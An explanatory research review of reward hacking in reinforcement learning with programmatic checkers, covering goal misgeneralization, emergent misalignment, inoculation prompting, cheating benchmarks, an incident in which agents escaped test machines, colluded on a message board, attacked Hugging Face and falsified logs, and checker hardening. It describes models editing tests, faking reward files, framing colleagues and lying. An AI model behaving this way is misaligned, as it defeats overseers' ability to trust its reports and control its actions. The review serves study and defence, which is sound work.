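The idea that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal is older than RLVR. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described agents that were trained only on correct feedback and kept their abilities in a new situation, but used them to pursue something the designers hadn't intended.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, another bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that bot with one that always took a wrong order. Although the agent could observe its own past rewards, it followed the new bot just as skilfully, steering around obstacles, and collected so many penalties that it would have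 scored better by standing still.

Shah and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary loss of ability. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed to generalize, but it wasn't competently pursuing any goal.

Their general explanation is that many different parameter settings for a network can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The settings that training produces depend on which patterns the network learns most easily, and partly on chance.

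More varied training sometimes solves the problem. In another of their examples, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, went back to collecting apples once they were gone.

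Variety helps less with the repaired median checker. To separate a model that writes correct functions from one that writes whatever a grader accepts, developers would need tasks where a grader accepts something incorrect, and would have to withhold the reward for it. If every checker in training is perfect, no such tasks exist. Adding a thousand more perfectly graded problems would make the model better at programming without favouring either disposition.

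### Honest solutions that taught cheating

In those examples, the agents misbehaved in situations unlike their training. In August 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner published an experiment that used exactly the same kind of problem for training and testing.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with test cases in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so a function could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add the special case, and it added one in 28% of its solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples. They then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

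Every training example ended in an honest function, but on new problems the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the encouragement to cheat in the prompt during fine-tuning, cheating fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In one trace, the model considered building a workaround for the wrong tests, then decided to write the correct logic first. Fine-tuning on traces like this teaches the model to think about workarounds when nobody has suggested them.

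GRPO reinforces reasoning in a similar way. Leaving out clipping and any penalty, its update for a solution y, written after a prompt x, is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here A is the solution's advantage, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y after x, and ∇ gives the change in the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. A perfect checker ensures that A is positive only for correct solutions. But y includes the reasoning as well as the answer, x is the whole prompt, and the checker evaluates neither the reasoning nor the prompt. In fine-tuning on chosen examples, A is always 1. Azarbal and colleagues sampled y after one prompt, then trained the model to produce it after a different prompt.

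Among other models, the same 146 examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Those two also already thought about tests a good deal, so learning from honest endings presumably mattered more for them than learning to think about tests. But in every model, removing the encouragement from the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in.

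Readers objected that the experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, that 146 examples is very few, and that the language model that judged which solutions were honest could have missed some dishonest ones. Azarbal replied that a manual search had found two or three special-cased functions, which the team removed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Several readers wanted to see the model fine-tuned on the functions without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the explanation based on reasoning would be wrong.

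For RLVR, the mismatch between prompts matters most. An ordinary run uses the same prompt to sample solutions and to train on them, and in this experiment that arrangement reduced cheating. The researchers thought their mechanism was almost certainly not why released models cheat. But they showed that perfectly correct labels, on problems just like the test problems, don't determine whether a model will cheat. This fits Turner's view of reward as a tool for shaping a network.

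Azarbal later worked on recontextualization, a method that runs the procedure in the opposite direction. It samples answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trains on them under prompts that permit it (Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*).

### Could cheat-proof training produce a cheat?

Byrnes raised a similar possibility about OpenAI's o3. Its training may never have rewarded cheating, but still pushed the model towards ruthless consequentialism, which means pursuing results with little regard for how it gets them. The model might then lie and cheat in ordinary use, where nothing stops it. Byrnes didn't claim that this had happened. He wanted people who blame reward hacking in training to say openly that they assume a cheat-proof training process would have prevented the problem.

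Suppose a model trains on thousands of problems with hidden, protected tests, and earns reward by persistently trying one approach after another. On a typical task, this produces a correct function. If a user later asks for something impossible and leaves the test file editable, the same persistence could lead the model to edit the tests.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a control run in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that comes close to testing the idea. They took two versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had already trained to follow a set of written rules, and trained both on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith. They restored the tests before grading so that the models couldn't pass by editing them. They then measured cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass only by cheating.

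Cheating mostly stayed low. Both models cheated less than before on the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks. On its contest problems, one model cheated 0.5% of the time and the other 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% when the researchers trained the same models on tasks with exploitable checkers. But lying increased on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models will state things they believe are false when pressured. The rate rose from 18.6% to 25.2% for one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% for the other.

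Each figure for the control comes from a single run, so the increase in lying could be partly chance. Rajan's audit also found wrong fixes among the SWE-smith patches that passed, so the checker wasn't perfect. The result gives Byrnes's hypothesis little support on cheating and slightly more on honesty.

### Training on long tasks

Hubinger makes a more general argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It runs as follows:

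1. Developers will have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gathering resources and influence helps with almost any such task, so the training rewards it.
2. Enough of this training produces a coherent agent with long-term goals. Smaller amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character that the model already learned to imitate in pretraining.
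3. Most agents with long-term goals would have a reason to appear aligned during training, so that training doesn't change those goals.
4. Once an agent does this, rewards based on outcomes no longer correct its goals, which can be or become anything.

If the task is to make money, a program can check the result exactly by reading the bank balance. Hubinger argues that training on tasks like Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business, would select for acquiring resources, seeking power and self-preservation. A more accurate checker wouldn't help with any of these, because the program already reads the balance exactly.

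Hubinger treats this as an inner alignment problem, but the first step is at least partly about the reward. An agent that maximizes profit by any means would do things people consider bad, so a reward for profit alone fails his 2020 definition of outer alignment for the same reason a reward for paperclips does. The problem is purely one of generalization only if the reward also covers how the agent made the money.

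The argument applies less to the tasks that dominated early RLVR, because influence over other people doesn't help a model add up the primes below 20. It applies more as developers move from tasks with single answers to projects that take days, where extra computing power or access might raise the pass rate.

In a talk in early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this problem would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He gave 10–15% to the danger that reinforcement learning accidentally selects a misaligned character from those the model can already imitate, and 5–10% to misalignment from pretraining alone. In November 2025 he lowered the last figure to 1–5%. He gave no new number for long tasks, but still called them the most concerning case and thought that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.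 Hubinger wants researchers to study it by deliberately building small models that go wrong in this way.

### When reward hacking spreads

These problems can arise even with a good checker. A bad checker can also affect generalization, so the two parts of the alignment problem aren't independent.

The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in November 2025 on models trained in coding environments from the company's production training. The models learned to exploit the checkers. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious actors, although nothing in the coding tasks had rewarded this. Some of the misconduct involved undermining human oversight. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

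MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught the models about the loopholes, so the hacks weren't entirely spontaneous. They did this either by putting hints in the prompt or by training the models on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and reports that describe the hacks.

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, found that training on even trivial hacks can affect a model's behavior on other tasks. The data consist of 1,073 tasks, of which only 100 involve programming. In a typical task, a user asks for a thank-you note and says it will be scored on how often it uses words like "grateful". The assistant then stuffs the note with them. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report that models fine-tuned on such conversations also gamed new and more realistic tasks, and that some of the models, though not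 all, became misaligned in other ways. Since the models learned by imitation, this doesn't show how often reinforcement learning with a checker would produce the same effects.

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. One 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario, but its average misconduct rate across six tests was only 12.8%. The same kind of model also drifted slightly towards misconduct in a control run with the loopholes closed, as Byrnes's hypothesis would predict.

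Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many kinds of exploitable coding task without telling them that any hacks existed. Both models learned to hack the tasks often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, especially coding tasks, but they did about as well as before on tests of character and of behaviour in simulated workplaces.

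Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suggest that synthetic documents about reward hacking teach a model to treat it as a single trait, which the model may associate with a malicious character. A model that finds hacks by chance might not make that connection. They acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples.

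A faulty checker can do damage well beyond the tasks it grades, but whether it does depends on the model and what information it already has about hacking. Developers who see such damage can try repairing the checker, which was one of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

### The same reward with a different prompt

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, leaves the checker unchanged. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a passage to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they showed much less of the wider misconduct.

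Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and gave it hints about the loopholes. One version of the prompt added that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They did five runs for each condition and scored the models on ten measures of misconduct, including deceiving users and framing a colleague. Models that learned to hack without permission became clearly worse, but those that learned with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

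The added sentences change x in the formula for GRPO's update. The checker still rewards the same hacks, so a hack has a positive advantage with or without the sentences. Training without them makes the model more likely to break the rules without permission, while training with them makes it more likely to hack when told that it may. The same reward produced different dispositions, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

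Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn from their pretraining text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that permission to hack keeps training from activating this association. They tried to break the association in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view in debates. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models that had not read the documents, so its stated view of hacking did not predict how it would generalize. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models, where higher is worse.

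Inoculation hasn't worked everywhere. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they tried several prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per prompt. Results also differ on whether inoculation reduces cheating itself. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models that cheated almost every time when given an instruction used only in training nearly stopped once it was removed. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models inoculated during reinforcement learning on coding tasks still cheated between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt.

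Where inoculation does work, the model seems to learn the behaviour and tie it to a context. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that brought out a bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four settings where they could measure this. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models fine-tuned on insecure code. Inoculated models behaved well by default, but prompts resembling the inoculation brought the misconduct back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code did so to some degree. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also supports the interpretation that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default without making it inaccessible.

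Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic still used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic would not need it if its checkers were perfect, so its use suggests that the company expected some of its rewards to be exploitable.

### Can good character withstand a bad reward?

A model's character before reinforcement learning might also affect what it learns from a reward. A few false positives might do little harm if the model were already firmly honest. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by giving gpt-oss-20b a constitution, a written set of rules for its behaviour. The rules included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The researchers taught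 the model these rules with synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning graded by a language model. Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheeses.

They then trained it on coding tasks with exploitable checkers. On ImpossibleBench's contest problems, the original gpt-oss-20b went from cheating 3% of the time to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat, despite the rule against gaming evaluations. Giving a reason for the rules, rather than simply assigning them, made no clear difference. But on the mostly non-coding tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the models with a constitution cheated only about half as often as the original model after the same training.

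In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests worded as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with a constitution to about 60%. By step 120 the rates were almost equal. But before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. In the coding experiment, some of the cheating by models with a constitution was also harder for other models to detect.

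These rewards were deliberately bad, and much worse than a checker with occasional false positives. The researchers used only one small model and trained it once on each constitution. Within those limits, the reward largely determined what the models did on tasks like the ones it graded. The earlier training affected how they justified their behavior and how they acted on other kinds of task.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether developers can rely on other training to teach good conduct. They mixed conversation questions, graded against the constitution, into about a quarter of each step of the coding training. On ImpossibleBench, the models cheated at least as much as when the added conversations were ordinary chat. On the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks they cheated less, in 26% and 24% of cases, compared with 37% for both models trained with ordinary chat. What the models learned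 about gaming evaluations carried over to other single-turn requests, but not to the coding tasks where ignoring it earned reward.

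## What does cheating by released models show about their training rewards?

When Khursheed and colleagues trained a small model on exploitable checkers, it learned to cheat on similar tasks. Cheating by a released model does not establish that its training rewarded cheating, though people often infer this. The model gets no reward after release, and a faulty checker is only one of several possible sources of the habit. Outsiders can measure the cheating fairly well, but tracing it back to the training reward is much harder.

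### Measuring cheating

An honest success and a successful cheat can earn the same score, so researchers need a way to tell them apart. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description. One version changes a single expected value. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, a test might require 3 for [3, 1, 2], whose median is 2. The other version adds a contradictory test, so the function would have to return both 2 and 3 for the same list. A correct function fails both versions, and any solution that passes must have violated the description.

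The models had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of contest-style problems with one changed value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote functions that counted how often the tests had called them and gave different answers to the same input.

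Those results date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. The tasks also had no honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them also fairly old, on longer tasks that a model could complete honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty one along with made-up figures.

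In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution to a puzzle, so that a program could record each use. The 12 models' average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of cheating poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of its attempts. GLM-5.1 opened the solutions in 10% of attempts and read its opponent's private instructions in 60%.

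The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, in its tests of hacking skills. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model check the record of each attempt for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the reviewing model can miss cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

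Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either number a robust measurement.

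All these rates depend on the test as well as the model. Thaman gave the same models fewer opportunities to cheat by protecting the grading files and tightening the checks. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

### Three possible causes

When a released model cheats, a checker may have rewarded the same kind of cheating in training. Anthropic gave this explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for specific test cases. Anthropic can inspect its own training records, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

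Alternatively, training may have rewarded only honest work but left a disposition that leads to cheating elsewhere, as Byrnes suggested might have happened with o3. Some evidence fits this explanation. All 13 models Thaman tested cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, even though the easier versions had the same shortcuts. But a model that learned to cheat because a faulty checker rewarded it might also cheat more on hard tasks.

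The model may also have misunderstood what the user would allow. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file containing the answers and copied them. The instructions didn't mention this file or forbid reading it, and some people would call the shortcut sensible. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Similarly, when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models often described what they had done as allowed.

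Clearer instructions reduce cheating, which gives this explanation some support. On contest problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Under the loosest prompt, models had to follow the description and pass all the tests, although no solution could do both. Under the strictest, they had to stop if a test was wrong. But o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt, and on SWE-bench tasks a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly banning hacking reduced it in all five models they tried but did not eliminate it.

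Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop worked better in some cases. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Pass/fail rewards usually give no credit for stopping, so a model trained on them may have had little practice at it.

A model whose cheating depends strongly on the prompt can still have had a faulty training reward. In the experiments on inoculation prompting, models trained with a bad checker learned to hack, and then did so mainly when the prompt seemed to permit it.

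### Evidence that would separate them

A developer has three better sources of evidence than the released model's behaviour. It can search its training logs, compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), or train the model again with a repaired checker. The explanations predict different results:

| Evidence | Training rewarded cheating | Honest training generalized badly | The model misread its instructions |
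|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Rewarded solutions include cheats | Rewarded solutions are honest | Rewarded solutions are honest |
| Checkpoints | Cheating rises as rewarded cheats become common | Cheating rises without rewarded cheats | Cheating depends mainly on the wording of the task |
| Training again with a repaired checker | Cheating falls | Cheating remains | Cheating remains |

Training logs are the easiest evidence to examine, but they can't show on their own whether a faulty reward caused a released model to cheat. If they contain rewarded cheats, the reward was faulty by Byrnes's standard, but the model might have cheated after release even if those cheats had gone unrewarded. If a search finds none, the reward may have been sound or the search may have missed them.

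Retraining a model is the most direct way to test what caused it to cheat. Meituan retrained its theorem prover, which then produced far fewer invalid proofs. Repeating a frontier training run for this purpose alone would be very expensive.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is a rough substitute for comparing checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mostly from example responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four task families.

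Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining, so the gap may not reflect badly on verifiable rewards. V3 may have learned good conduct from example responses, which R1-Zero was not trained on. Even if reinforcement learning caused the whole gap, the comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek's checkers rewarded cheating or only persistence. It would be more informative to test checkpoints from R1-Zero's training run and examine the solutions that earned reward at each stage.

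### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the isolated computers on which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is therefore mostly evidence about an unreleased model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than its products have.

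The break-in happened during a test called ExploitGym, which gives a model a piece of software with a known weakness. The model has to use that weakness to retrieve a string of text, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the weakness can't be exploited in the required way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks.

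The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to share ways of cheating. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the software. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's checker tested only the flag. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a second check on how the model obtained the flag, and they didn't know that OpenAI had left this check out. METR concluded that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions.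 The agents did more damage because they wrongly believed that OpenAI was also checking how they obtained the flags.

OpenAI then reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that some of them had rewarded similar behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It accessed the original through a flaw in the test set-up, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent needed to set the time on a post, but its tools couldn't do this. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs.

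These are outer failures in Byrnes's sense. They happened in a leading company's own training, so they are better evidence about training rewards than any cheating rate for a released model. OpenAI says only that reinforcing such behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in the test.

OpenAI's account also includes bad generalization. The company had trained agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes this training led them to contact one another without permission in other tasks. A faulty reward then reinforced the unauthorized contact, so it may not be possible to clearly attribute the misconduct to either the legitimate training or the faulty reward.

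Misread instructions explain less of what happened. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but considered the goal anyway, and others recognized the attack was wrong and withdrew. The instructions still made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the system prompt and software it uses in its products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

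METR and Redwood didn't investigate the training runs, so the evidence about them comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to millions of attempts and improved its search after learning what to look for, but it could still have missed some rewarded cheating. A rise in cheating during training also doesn't prove that rewarding it caused the break-in. Closing the loopholes that rewarded cheating and training the model again would be a stronger test of the cause.

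### Why similar training gives different rates

Reinforcement learning with checkers is now standard in the industry, yet cheating rates in Thaman's benchmark ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Among models from the same company, those that Thaman judged to rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited the tasks in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. But the two Claude 4.5 models had rates of 0%, so training on verifiable rewards probably does not inevitably produce a model that cheats often. AISI found no clear relationship between ability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

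The differences don't show which details matter. A developer can lower its model's rate by repairing checkers, by penalizing cheating in other training, or by using prompts that keep a learned hack from spreading. Only repairing checkers improves the task reward itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced better monitoring, more alignment training and graders that assess how a model completed a task. It also said that many of its advances in alignment were already going into its next generation of models. If those models cheat less, outsiders will find it hard to tell which change was responsible.

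Other training may also hide a bad reward's effects on easier tasks but not on harder ones. The two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder tasks. Either increase alone could be chance, but both fit the pattern of increases across all 13 models. Thaman suggests that alignment training suppresses exploits until the honest solution becomes too difficult.

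A low observed rate of cheating can be a bad sign if the model has learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models showed far less misconduct.

Developers could publish a more useful figure, the share of rewarded solutions in their training logs that a stricter review finds to be cheats. This would be an estimate, since reviewers also miss cheats, but it would measure the reward directly. Comparing the share across checkpoints would also show whether training was making the problem worse before the model was released.

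## Can checkers improve as fast as the models they grade?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced better monitoring and stricter graders. Such repairs make a checker more accurate for current models. A stronger model may find a weakness that the repairs missed, so a checker has to keep improving to stay nearly correct.

### One team's attempt to keep up

In *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team assesses checkers by three measures. Scalability is whether grading takes few enough resources to be practical in training. Faithfulness is how fully the grade reflects what the user wants. Robustness is whether the grade stays faithful on unusual inputs and under pressure from an improving policy. The team thinks most checkers manage only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what people want. Language-model judges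 are scalable and more faithful, but a strong policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but can't grade enough attempts for a training run.

To make its tests more faithful, the team looked for training tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. One instruction read only "do-while loop", but the tests also required a different feature of the language. Another was to write code to delete a dataset, but the tests required a message containing a spelling mistake.

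The team built a filter for such tasks, in which a language-model agent explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The agent was tested on tasks that people had labelled, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Across all versions tried, it scored at least 0.90 for clarity and at most 0.81 for matching. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same.

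The team had also removed later commits from the projects' histories, since these might reveal the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for suspect behaviour by Qwen-Turbo, the model in training:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
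| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

Only the two behaviours that brought in outside information passed more often than average. The low pass rates for tampering don't prove it was useless, because the model may have tried it mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Some of the categories are also broad. In the paper's example of changing tests, the agent had only added a new test file to reproduce a bug.

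The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalizes suspicious ways of getting information, such as opening the original developers' fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
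|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

In the paper's introduction, the team credits the filter and the monitor together for these changes. But they compared training with and without the monitor, and tested the filter on a different version of the model.

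The 20-point increase in clean solutions probably overstates the gain in skill. If a model looks up a fix it could have written itself, the solution counts as hacked. Once the monitor discourages looking things up, the model can write the same fix itself, and the solution counts as clean even though the model is no more skilled. The monitor also labels which solutions are hacked, so a solution that uses a trick missing from its list counts as clean. Testing both models with all outside information blocked would compare their skill more fairly.

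### Does every fixed reward fail?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable. In its training run without the monitor, for example, the rate of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end while the pass rate stayed high.

This shows one fixed reward failing with one policy. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so its results don't show how much the updates helped. A better test of the general claim would keep one checker unchanged, train several generations of models against it, and use a stricter review to count the false positives for each generation.

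The paper also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as it should. But the theorem doesn't depend on how capable a policy is, and it allows a checker that never accepts an incorrect program, as long as the checker rejects some correct ones. A sound proof checker is a fixed reward of this kind, so the claim is too strong as a general rule, though it may well hold for ordinary software tests.

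### Hardening the checker

Much of the practical work is keeping the model's code away from the program that grades it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) present a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps, and describe how they attacked their own checkers while building it.

In one attack, the submitted code started a background process that overwrote the reward file with a 1. The checker now passes the score through a channel that the agent can't write to. In another, an encryption function stored its outputs and returned them when the timing test repeated an input. It ran 194 times as fast as the starting version, while the reference solution ran 38 times as fast. The checker now changes the inputs on every timed call.

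Zeng and colleagues also rebuild each program from its source code in a separate container. They run it under a user account that can't read the expected outputs, and they hide most of the tests. Where the official tests are public, they also grade on altered versions, so a model can't pass by repeating the published answers. The same approach would work for the median task, where the checker could generate new random lists at grading time and compare the program's answers with those of a trusted function. A lookup table would almost certainly fail that check.

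Hidden tests catch honest mistakes as well. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements, called floats, the wrong sizes. Only 2 public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden ones. If the public tests had been the training reward, this program would have received the full reward. Across all nine models, when an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the checker still failed the step 57% of the time.

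These checkers grade a benchmark, so they have not been tested against thousands of training steps that reward whatever passes. Reflection, an AI company, used similar defences in a large training run for its model Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. Reflection chose nearly a million training tasks from a pool of several million.

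For software tasks, Reflection grades each patch in a separate environment and deletes any project history that might reveal the solution. A language model then examines the code of every patch that passes, and if it finds a hack, the reward becomes zero. This judge can't recognize a copied fix, so deleting the history is the main defence against copying.

For command-line tasks, Reflection gave an attacking agent a list of known hacks and told it to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discarded every task the agent hacked. It also discarded tasks that a strong model had failed in every attempt, which removes impossible tasks but also some that are just hard.

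Better models can improve this kind of defence. In Rajan's audits of coding tasks, a newer attacker model found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as an older one. But this filter removes only the weaknesses that the attacker finds, and a training run makes many more attempts than the attacker does.

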